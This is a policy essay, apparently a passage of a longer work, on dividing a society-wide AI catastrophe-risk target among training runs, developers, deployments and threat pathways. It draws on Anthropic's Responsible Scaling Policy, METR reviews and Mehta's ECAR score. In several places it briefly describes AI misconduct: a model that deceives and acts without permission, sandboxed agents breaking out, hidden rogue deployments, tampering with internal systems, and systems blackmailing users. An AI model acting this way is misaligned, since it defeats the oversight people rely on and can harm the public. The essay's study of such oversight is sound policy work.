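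Developers already build several models on one base. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived more than its predecessor and tended to act without permission. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to train the same base model with further reinforcement learning. As with the grid attack, somebody would have to split the risk from models that share a base between the base run and each model's own final run.

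A regulator could count the risk of the base model alone against the base run, and count against each later run whatever risk it adds. Suppose Larkfield's first Alder run creates a 0.01% yearly risk of a catastrophic grid attack, and the second, which teaches Alder to operate a computer, raises it to 0.05%. The regulator would count 0.01 percentage points against the first run and 0.04 against the second. This seems fair because the second run could not have happened without the first, so their order is not an accident of release dates. But if a thief steals the base model and carries out the second run in secret, the extra 0.04 points belong to a run the regulator doesn't know about. Counting them against Larkfield's first run would at least give the company a reason to guard the base model.

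### Equal runs, unequal danger

Even if everyone agreed on where a training run ended, its size could be a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does better on many tasks when it uses more compute to answer a question, and the training run's total includes none of that compute. A model can therefore become more capable after training just because its users give it more compute for each question. Users might also run hundreds of small models together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

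Distillation has a similar effect. Under recital 111, Alder Mini's total would probably include the compute that Larkfield used to generate Alder's answers, but not the much larger amount it used to train Alder, although Alder Mini's abilities depend on that training.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion and expect regulators to update their thresholds. They admit that it is not obvious whether thresholds should rise or fall. A lower threshold would account for more efficient training but would also cover more small firms, and regulators might want a higher one if today's large models turn out to be fairly safe.

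Suppose two training runs each use 10^26 FLOP. In the first, the developer removes dangerous virology from the training data and keeps the model off the internet. In the second, the developer leaves the virology in and lets the model use tools on a live network, which OpenAI now considers irresponsible for frontier training. Suppose also that the first run carries a risk of one in a million and the second one in 20,000, counting both training and later use. If the year's target is one in 10,000 and there are ten runs of this size, each run's equal share is one in 100,000. The first run's risk is a tenth of its share, but the second's is five times its share, so its developer must make it much safer or cancel it.

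This result depends on a separate risk estimate for each run. If the regulator inferred risk from compute alone, both runs would get the same estimate, and the regulator would have to approve both or block both. Making the shares proportional to compute would not help, because the runs are the same size. Proportional shares would stop companies from gaining allowance by splitting one run into several, since the pieces would add up to the same share. But a run ten times as large would get ten times the permitted risk, so a company could increase its allowance by buying more chips.

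For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the 2023 US order set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Two runs of equal size could therefore face different requirements depending on their data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the lower threshold made sense, because there is little evidence on how biological models improve with compute, and data quality matters much more for specialised tools.

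Some dangers come from combining models from two training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could supply the knowledge and the ability to act on it. The developer could write an accurate safety case for each run and still miss this danger unless someone also examined the two models together.

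## Counting by developer

If a regulator counted by developer, Larkfield would have one share of the risk target for everything it does. That share would cover the danger from the powerful agent, from the weaker model with the biological knowledge, and from using the two together. Nobody would need to decide whether the next version of Alder counts as a separate model.

The account would also include risks that don't come from any particular model, which a regulator could miss even after testing every model a company owned. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models. Another company vets its staff poorly and hires a saboteur who disables its safety systems. A third quietly abolishes an internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

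Faults can also spread within a company. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might help train its successors or monitor the company's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The danger depends on the model and on the staff, trading strategies and smaller models used with it, and a rule about large models might cover none of those other factors.

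Suppose Larkfield's share is two in 100,000 per year. The company estimates the risk from Alder at 1.0 in 100,000, from Birch at 0.2, from the two models working together at 0.3, and from theft of its training methods at 0.4. The total is 1.9, just within the share. If a new version of Alder adds 0.3, Larkfield exceeds its share, but it can choose which risk to reduce. Better protection against theft might cost less than restricting Alder. Counting by developer has the advantage of allowing this trade, which a separate share for each model would not. But the trade relies on accurate estimates, and a company could claim a large, hard-to-check benefit from new security measures to make room for a riskier product.

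### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending to decide whether the rules apply to it. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine spending with a test based on training compute. In 2025, they estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems.

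Companies change more slowly than models, which is one reason to base the threshold on research spending. A legislator with no technical training can follow a company's research budget more easily than the latest training method, and the law would need fewer updates. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups.

Another reason to use a spending threshold is that it doesn't discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities in their models. If the rules applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid them by not testing for those abilities.

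Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks and drug manufacturers. US law regulates medicines mainly product by product, and what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so US law regulates many financial services through the firm. AI is closer to banking in this respect. If Larkfield weakened Alder's monitoring, every product built on Alder would be less safe within hours.

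They leave open what the rules should require. One possibility they describe, without endorsing it, is that developers would report regularly on new abilities and dangerous behaviour in any of their models, whether in training, in storage or in use. A developer might also have to report any major decision likely to increase risk substantially, whether it called the decision a new model, an update or a new way of training.

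Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about what rules should apply to, and they do not propose a numerical share of risk for any company. Their $1 billion threshold would cover both a company that spends $1.1 billion and one that spends $30 billion, without setting how much risk either is allowed to pose.

It would also leave out developers below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models. A regulator dividing a risk target would have to reserve part of it for small developers, just as it would for small training runs. That reserve would probably have to grow as dangerous abilities became cheaper.

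### Several reactors on one site

Nuclear power is a precedent for counting several sources of danger under one operator. Ball and Ramakrishnan rank nuclear-style supervision, with site-specific operating licences and continuous inspections, among the strictest forms that company-based regulation could take.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to a reactor's core. If six reactors on one site each just met it, the expected number of damaged cores there would be six in 10,000 years. The operator could add a seventh reactor that met the benchmark, even though the total for the site would rise. Under a limit for the whole site, the operator would have to make the other six safer first.

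Reactors at the same site can fail together, so adding up their individual risks isn't enough. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. When failures coincide, accidents are rarer than the sum of the separate risks suggests, but each one is worse, and the same emergency crew has to deal with all the failed reactors. An analysis that takes one reactor at a time and assumes its neighbours are working normally will miss this.

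The same security team guards Alder and Birch, the same software monitors them, and a thief who gets into Larkfield's servers might take both. Analysts assessing the developer as a whole would have to look for these common causes of failure as well as add up the risk from each model.

The precedent supports a limit on a site more than a limit on a company. A site limit would leave out the risk from plants that a utility owns elsewhere, whereas a developer's share would cover everything the company runs. Inspectors also know which reactors to include because reactors stay in one place, while an AI company can start running another thousand copies of a model in an afternoon.

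### What a company-wide risk report covers

The Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes are the closest thing in practice to a developer's account. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, calls for a report every three to six months, whether or not the company has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

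Anthropic's reports cover every model it has released to the public. They also cover an internal model if the company decides that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this means any model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. The reports can leave out other internal models and models still in training, although OpenAI now treats some training runs as among its most dangerous work.

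For each threat, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Marginal risk matters only if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry's systems is high, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems would pose risks anyway. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on this argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

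This is better than reporting marginal risk alone, which would let a company report little risk from a dangerous product because a competitor's product is equally dangerous. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

The list of threats is less complete. The policy requires analysis of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It does not require analysis of cyberattacks, though Anthropic may add other threats. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the February 2026 rewrite removed references to cyber operations without giving a reason. It suggests that Anthropic may now think such attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If Larkfield adopted the same list, its report could leave out the attack on the power grid.

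Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across all situations. It also argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. This is a good reason to include internal models, since an account limited to public products would miss the use that Anthropic considers more likely to lead to such a catastrophe.

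Anthropic did raise one risk rating in the report. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), it raised the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. METR, which had access to non-public data, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

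On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, so the unit it assesses is the developer. But it has not adopted a number that could be part of a society-wide total, and a regulator cannot compare a rating of "low" with a share of two in 100,000.

### A threshold that the company met and its model did not

The automated-research threshold shows why the choice between model and developer matters. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and likely to accelerate further.

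In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this acceleration. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Three unreleased models contributed to it, and two of them finished training too late for the August report. The policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed, so a developer's account can still be several weeks out of date.

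On 10 November, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A regulator who read only the system card would have missed the statement about the company, which was the more important of the two.

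Anthropic's policy still mixes two units, the model and the developer. It requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. It is unclear whether this rule applies when the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

Outside review also has limits. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster and so worsen the danger that worried METR. This is a fair reason to withhold the details from competitors, but not from a regulator that had to check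 the company's share.

### The cost of holding back alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) resembled a fixed limit on the company, because it committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the reason it gave is also the main objection to counting by developer.

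Society cares about the total risk, which depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to plan for.

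If the target of one in 10,000 is divided equally among five developers, each gets a share of two in 100,000. If four of them keep to their shares but the fifth runs a risk of 50 in 100,000, the total is 58 in 100,000, almost six times the target. If Larkfield, one of the four, shut down, the total would fall only to 56 in 100,000.

Anthropic replaced its old commitment with two promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that led Anthropic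 to rewrite its commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises don't cover.

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, agree that the collective-action problem is real but worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would be a credible warning because it is expensive, and it could push governments to act. A report that admits the risk is too high while defending the release would attract less attention. Other companies based their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too.

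Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks sufficient regulation looks unlikely. They recognise the political difficulty but find that Anthropic is doing less than its own reasoning calls for. They add that the company could have made some unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models.

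Their overall view became more favourable after they studied the policy closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had a clause allowing weaker safeguards if competitors were careless. Keeping a commitment with such a clause would have tempted the company to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic also argued that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare them reached, since that could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. A numerical share would create the same temptation, because the company's own risk estimate might determine whether it had to stop.

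Critics outside GovAI have been less forgiving. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin listed the loss of the commitment among his reasons to doubt the company, along with its $500 billion in computing deals and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law. His examples are evidence that the company will accept some disadvantages for safety, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year if its share of the risk target required it.

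By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had begun a six-week delay in its development of new models, planned to last until January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough. So a leading developer can slow down by itself for a while, although six weeks is a weak test of whether it could withstand falling behind.

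### Three developers and one catastrophe

How much a company reduces the total risk by stopping depends on how its risk combines with everyone else's. In a deliberately pessimistic example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Each also has a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough to prevent this. All three are equally likely to build one first, and the first system determines the outcome, because a safe one would stop any dangerous successor.

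The chance that at least one developer succeeds is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%, and the first system is unsafe nine times out of ten. With three developers and with two, the probability of catastrophe is

$$P_3 = 0.9\,(1 - 0.2^3) = 89.28\%, \qquad P_2 = 0.9\,(1 - 0.2^2) = 86.4\%.$$

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk, less than a tenth of an equal share of the total (29.76 points). Each of the three adds the same amount when the other two are already counted, so these additions sum to 8.64 points and leave more than 80 unassigned. If all three stopped, the whole 89.28 points would disappear, but one developer stopping alone would remove only 2.88.

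Absolute risk is a better measure here. Each developer's system has a 29.76% chance of being the first to cause the catastrophe. These chances sum exactly to the total risk because only one system can be first.

The gap between the risk a developer adds and an equal share of the total is so large because the danger is so large. If each developer has an 80% chance of building the system, somebody else will probably build it anyway. If each has a 0.1% chance instead, the third developer adds 0.0898 percentage points of risk, almost the same as an equal third of the total, which is 0.0899. If developers' chances of success were independent, a company could hardly excuse itself by pointing to its competitors at the levels of risk that a sensible target would allow.

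The developers' chances of success might not be independent. If a single discovery would let all three succeed, and none could succeed without it, the total in the grim example would be 72% however many developers there were. The example also assumes that a third developer does not make the others hurry. If competition led them to spend less time on alignment, the third would add more than 2.88 points.

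Anthropic's argument concerns a developer that is more careful than its rivals, so suppose one of the three now has a 50% chance of aligning its system, while the others still have 10%. The risk with all three in the race is about 76%. If the careful developer withdraws, the risk rises to 86.4%, so stopping makes the world less safe, as Anthropic fears.

The careful developer's withdrawal would increase the risk only if its chance of success exceeded about 19%, nearly twice that of its rivals. Below that level, the world is safer if it stops, even though it is the most careful of the three. A company that relied on this argument would be estimating its own advantage, with a strong commercial reason to find it large enough.

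## Counting by deployment

A single share for Larkfield would cover both its chat app and its engineers' research tool, although its model, Alder, is far more dangerous in the research tool. In the chat app, Alder can only write text, and filters check what it writes. In the research tool, it has no filters, can change the company's code and can start new training runs. If each deployment had its own share of the risk target, Larkfield would have to make the research tool safer even if the chat app were harmless. Removing a permission would often be enough, and might take an afternoon, whereas retraining Alder could take months.

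The best argument for counting by deployment is that harm depends on a system's tools, users, access and safeguards, and the deployment is the only one of the five units that specifies them all. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate companies, write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" and regard safety mainly as a property of the systems and processes around a model.

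*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI models to vehicles. Inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats through a narrow street at 90 mph are more dangerous than experienced drivers taking more powerful Ford F-150 trucks through it at 10 mph. Similarly, the same model could pose very different risks as a public health chatbot, a legal adviser or a military surveillance tool.

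The comparison works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A badly driven Fiat can't destroy a city, and a model that knows nothing about biological weapons can't help much with them unless the rest of the system supplies the knowledge. Frazier and Reddie are mostly concerned with harms such as bias, errors and disinformation, and they accept that compute may be a rough guide to capability in areas such as synthetic biology. For catastrophic risk, a regulator would need to know both what the model can do and where it is running.

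### A safety case needs a setting

Safety cases already work this way, since each argues that a system is safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

The setting matters because it determines what can go wrong. A pump failure that is harmless in a car wash could kill people in a chemical plant, so no engineer can show that the pump is safe everywhere. Larkfield could write a fairly short safety case for its customer-service tool if Birch could only look up orders and refund up to $50. A reviewer could confirm those limits by reading the tool's list of permissions. Birch as a model has no such list, because a customer could connect it to almost anything.

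Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers focus too narrowly on the moment of deployment. Many AI safety cases argue that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made during development, and bird-strike tests are only part of the evidence. So a safety case can cover a single deployment, but much of its evidence has to come from the model's training, which the company running the system may know little about.

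### A share for each system, or a rate for each hour

A regulator could divide Larkfield's total risk allowance of 2.0 in 100,000 per year among its four deployments. The engineers' use of Alder might get 0.9, the coding agent 0.8, the chat app 0.2 and the customer-service tool 0.1. Each share covers a whole year's use, so if the coding agent is already at its limit and its use triples, Larkfield has to cut the risk of each hour's work by about two-thirds or ask the regulator to move some allowance from another product.

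The alternative is to copy aviation and limit the risk per hour of an agent's work. The regulator would not need to know how many systems there would be, but, as with aircraft, the total risk would grow with use. Let $r$ be the probability of a catastrophe per agent-hour and $H$ the number of hours that agents work in a year. If the hours are independent and the total risk is small, the yearly probability of at least one catastrophe is

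$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^H \approx rH.$$

With an invented rate of one in a trillion per hour and a target of one in 10,000 per year, the risk grows like this:

| Agent-hours per year | Agents working around the clock | Yearly risk | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | About 1,100 | 1 in 100,000 | One-tenth |
| 100 million | About 11,400 | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
| 1 billion | About 114,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times |

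Every agent in the table meets the same hourly limit. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour would be far too loose for this target, because eleven agents running continuously would use up nearly all of the target.

To divide a fixed target $T$, the regulator would have to limit the hours as well. If system $i$ has an hourly risk of $r_i$ and permission to run for $h_i$ hours, the regulator needs

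$$r_1h_1 + r_2h_2 + \dots + r_nh_n \le T.$$

A company that made its agent ten times safer per hour could run it for ten times as long on the same share of the risk target. This gives companies that want their products to grow a good incentive to make them safer.

But an agent-hour is a less stable measure than a flight-hour. Faster chips might let an agent do twice as much in an hour. More seriously, every copy of Alder has the same hidden flaws. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that training left Alder with a goal that would lead to catastrophe within days of any large deployment. The yearly risk is then one in 10,000 whether Alder works for ten million hours or a billion, so halving its hours would not reduce it.

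Misuse fits an hourly rate better, because each attempt is another chance to get past the safeguards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how these chances accumulate. If query $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding none. But a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

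Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities in a small test and use the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They tried this on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a product needs better safeguards, but too imprecise for enforcing a share, because a system that seemed to be at half its limit could really be at five times the limit.

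The forecasts also assume that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. It also found that estimates from many queries could accurately approximate the risk on new ones, so testers should at least try many wordings. The regulator would still have to estimate how often a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe.

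### Compute, autonomy and reach

A regulator who couldn't estimate these probabilities could use a cruder score instead. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes one for systems that AI companies use internally. It is modelled on Basel III, a set of international banking rules that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. The score, called *effective compute-at-risk* (ECAR), is

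$$\mathrm{ECAR} = C \times A \times R.$$

$C$ is the model's effective training compute, $A$ is its autonomy, and $R$ is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect if it were misaligned. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Mehta gives the example of a research agent with about 400 users inside a company. Its model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It has broad access to tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, which is fairly high for an internal tool, because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. Multiplying training compute, autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10^25.

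But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so Mehta uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. Using the top of the range gives companies a reason to disclose more. The agent has also had too little independent testing, and its safety behaviour becomes less reliable on long tasks. The company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and add no new users or tools.

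Multiplying by reach gives even a powerful model a score close to zero if it is in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no outside connections. This is misleading because reach can expand quickly once somebody connects the model to other systems, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold. With a minimum of 0.05 (an invented figure), the research agent would keep a score of about 10^25 even in a sandbox. Sandboxes can also fail, as in July 2026, when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test.

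Under ECAR, one model can have different scores in different systems, which reflects the main reason for counting by deployment. However, because the score is in FLOP, it can be used to rank deployments but not to tell whether their combined risk is below the target. The scale also depends on what other developers build. If a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, the research agent's autonomy value falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score halves, although the agent itself has not changed. Mehta considers this an advantage for monitoring the whole sector. With a fixed risk target, it would hide growing danger, as a moving baseline does, so a regulator should tie the scale to the systems of a particular year.

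### Dividing the risk inside one system

A company could also divide a deployment's share among the system's parts. *CENTRY* splits one system's budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and describes how to do this while the system is running. Monitoring software predicts the system's next interaction, measures how wrong the prediction was, and estimates which part is probably responsible. It can then restrict that part, for instance by limiting the hardware available.

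Suppose a system has a budget of 10 units of expected harm, with 2 for datasets, 3 for hardware and 5 for models. If the actual risks are 3, 1 and 2, the total is 6, which is within the budget, but the system still fails because the dataset risk is over its limit. The separate limits could help an engineer find the fault, but a regulator who cared only about the total would have no reason to intervene.

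*CENTRY* treats the split as a practical way to allocate risk, because the parts interact and the system's behaviour may not reveal which one caused a problem. The split leaves out external tools and human oversight, although these are among the best reasons to count by deployment. They can be added as extra components, and a company using the method for a share of the risk target would probably have to add them.

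### Fifty thousand accounts

Larkfield's deployments are easy to list because Larkfield runs all four. If it also sold access to Alder, 10,000 other companies might each build a system with its own tools and users. With five developers in the same position, there would be 50,000 systems, and each one's equal share of a one in 10,000 target would be two in a billion per year. Nobody could measure a risk that small for an AI product, and trying to would be of little use for most of the 50,000 systems.

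A regulator could put low-risk uses in a shared reserve, but would first have to decide which uses were low-risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can do this in advance, because advanced AI may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. They accept that rules on uses have some advantages. For example, a rule on financial trading could cover both an AI developer that trades with its own model and anyone else who does the same.

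They also warn that such rules can cover far too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The bill was about discrimination, and a rule limited to catastrophic risk would probably affect far fewer companies. But such a rule could still require businesses that know little about AI to answer technical questions that would challenge experts.

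Those businesses are badly placed to find the most worrying flaws. Training can leave a model with a tendency to deceive people, and a customer who sees only the finished product has little chance of detecting it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own users, and it makes little sense to hold those users responsible for preventing this. Frazier and Reddie want rules to focus on context, but they too think training data shapes a model in ways that later fine-tuning often can't fully correct. They therefore want developers to disclose information about their data so that experts can judge whether a model suits a particular use.

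Hidden flaws also make the accounts hard to add up. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that Alder has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe. The accounts of its 10,000 customers add up to 10% if each customer counts that risk in full, and to zero if they all assume that Larkfield is counting it. The regulator would get the right figure by counting the flaw once, against Alder, but it would then be counting by model rather than by deployment.

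Some dangers arise before deployment. An agent could escape during training or testing, and a regulator who counted only deployments would miss both risks. The risk of escape during training is one reason OpenAI wants safety cases for training runs.

### Deployments inside the company

Internal use is easier to include because it already counts as a deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why these systems can be riskier than public products. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

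A regulator counting these deployments would first have to decide when one begins. A public product has a launch date, but Larkfield's engineers might try Alder on a few tasks in January and depend on it by March without anyone deciding to deploy it. As of January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defined the word.

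One solution Kwon and Casper describe is to look at what a system does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it has weaker safeguards than usual. Another is to set a threshold for total compute used to run it. A compute threshold is easier to check, but could include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. For a risk target, the system's function seems the better test because it is closer to the source of the danger. A compute threshold could be a useful backup in case a company described everything it did as research.

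The regulator would also need a list of internal systems and their permissions, with a new risk estimate whenever either changed substantially. New York's law requires large developers to register but not to list their internal systems. Both states require a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data. In the three months between summaries, engineers could retrain a system many times and connect it to dozens of new tools. Each change might seem too small to report, even if together they made the system much more dangerous.

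Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep records of these changes for inspectors to audit. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers, since employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken the rules. US nuclear plants already accept closer supervision than this, with government inspectors on site who have real-time access to monitoring data.

An early test suggests that outsiders can assess internal AI systems if companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against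 security and monitoring.

The companies took part in METR's exercise voluntarily. They could redact private information about themselves, and could have withdrawn without the public finding out. A regulator enforcing shares of a risk target could not let a company leave when the results looked bad. METR also organised the exercise by company, so a regulator would still have to divide each company's risk among its internal systems.

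A rogue deployment would not appear on any list of deployments, because nobody would know it existed. The regulator would therefore have to count its risk in advance, against the system from which the agents might escape. Larkfield's share of the target for its engineers' use of Alder would have to cover the risk from copies of Alder that nobody at Larkfield had started.

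## Counting by threat pathway

To cause a catastrophe, a rogue copy of Alder would have to do something like break into a power grid's control systems and keep the power off for weeks, and people would have a chance to stop it at each step. Every AI catastrophe would happen through some chain of steps like this. A regulator could therefore divide the risk target among the chains, with one share for cyberattacks, another for biological weapons and another for loss of control.

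Engineers design many safeguards for a particular pathway. A filter that blocks questions about growing viruses doesn't protect the power grid, which needs a different safeguard, such as isolating its control systems. The other four units depend on pathways too, because Larkfield can't estimate the risk from Alder without working out how Alder could cause a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues recommend doing this with risk models, which trace the routes from a dangerous ability to harm. A company can use a risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

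Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a risk estimate needs a causal scenario behind it, and that weighing risks against costs requires an estimate as well as a scenario. In one arrangement they describe, developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Those limits could be shares of a risk target.

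A pathway account can also include attacks that no single company would notice. Suppose a terrorist group learns about viruses from a rival's model and uses Alder to plan the attack. Larkfield might see only harmless-looking planning, while the rival might see only biology questions. Someone studying the whole pathway would look for this combination.

Governments are better placed than companies to estimate risk by threat pathway. Developers know what their models can do, but intelligence agencies know more about who might misuse them, and Koessler and colleagues note that different government departments may hold the information on different types of risk. Splitting a pathway into steps also makes the estimate harder to rig. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack (the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing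 it), so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

### Whose list of pathways

Developers already sort their risks roughly by threat pathway, but their lists differ. The EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's framework list the same four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its list in February 2026, and its Risk Reports must now cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

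An attack on the power grid by criminals would therefore be on OpenAI's list but not Anthropic's, while the same attack by a misaligned Alder would probably be on both.

Automated research is an odd entry because it raises the risk on several pathways instead of leading to a particular disaster. It could make models better at biology, hacking and deception all at once. A company has good reason to watch for it, but a regulator who gave it a share of the target would have trouble deciding which deaths to count against that share.

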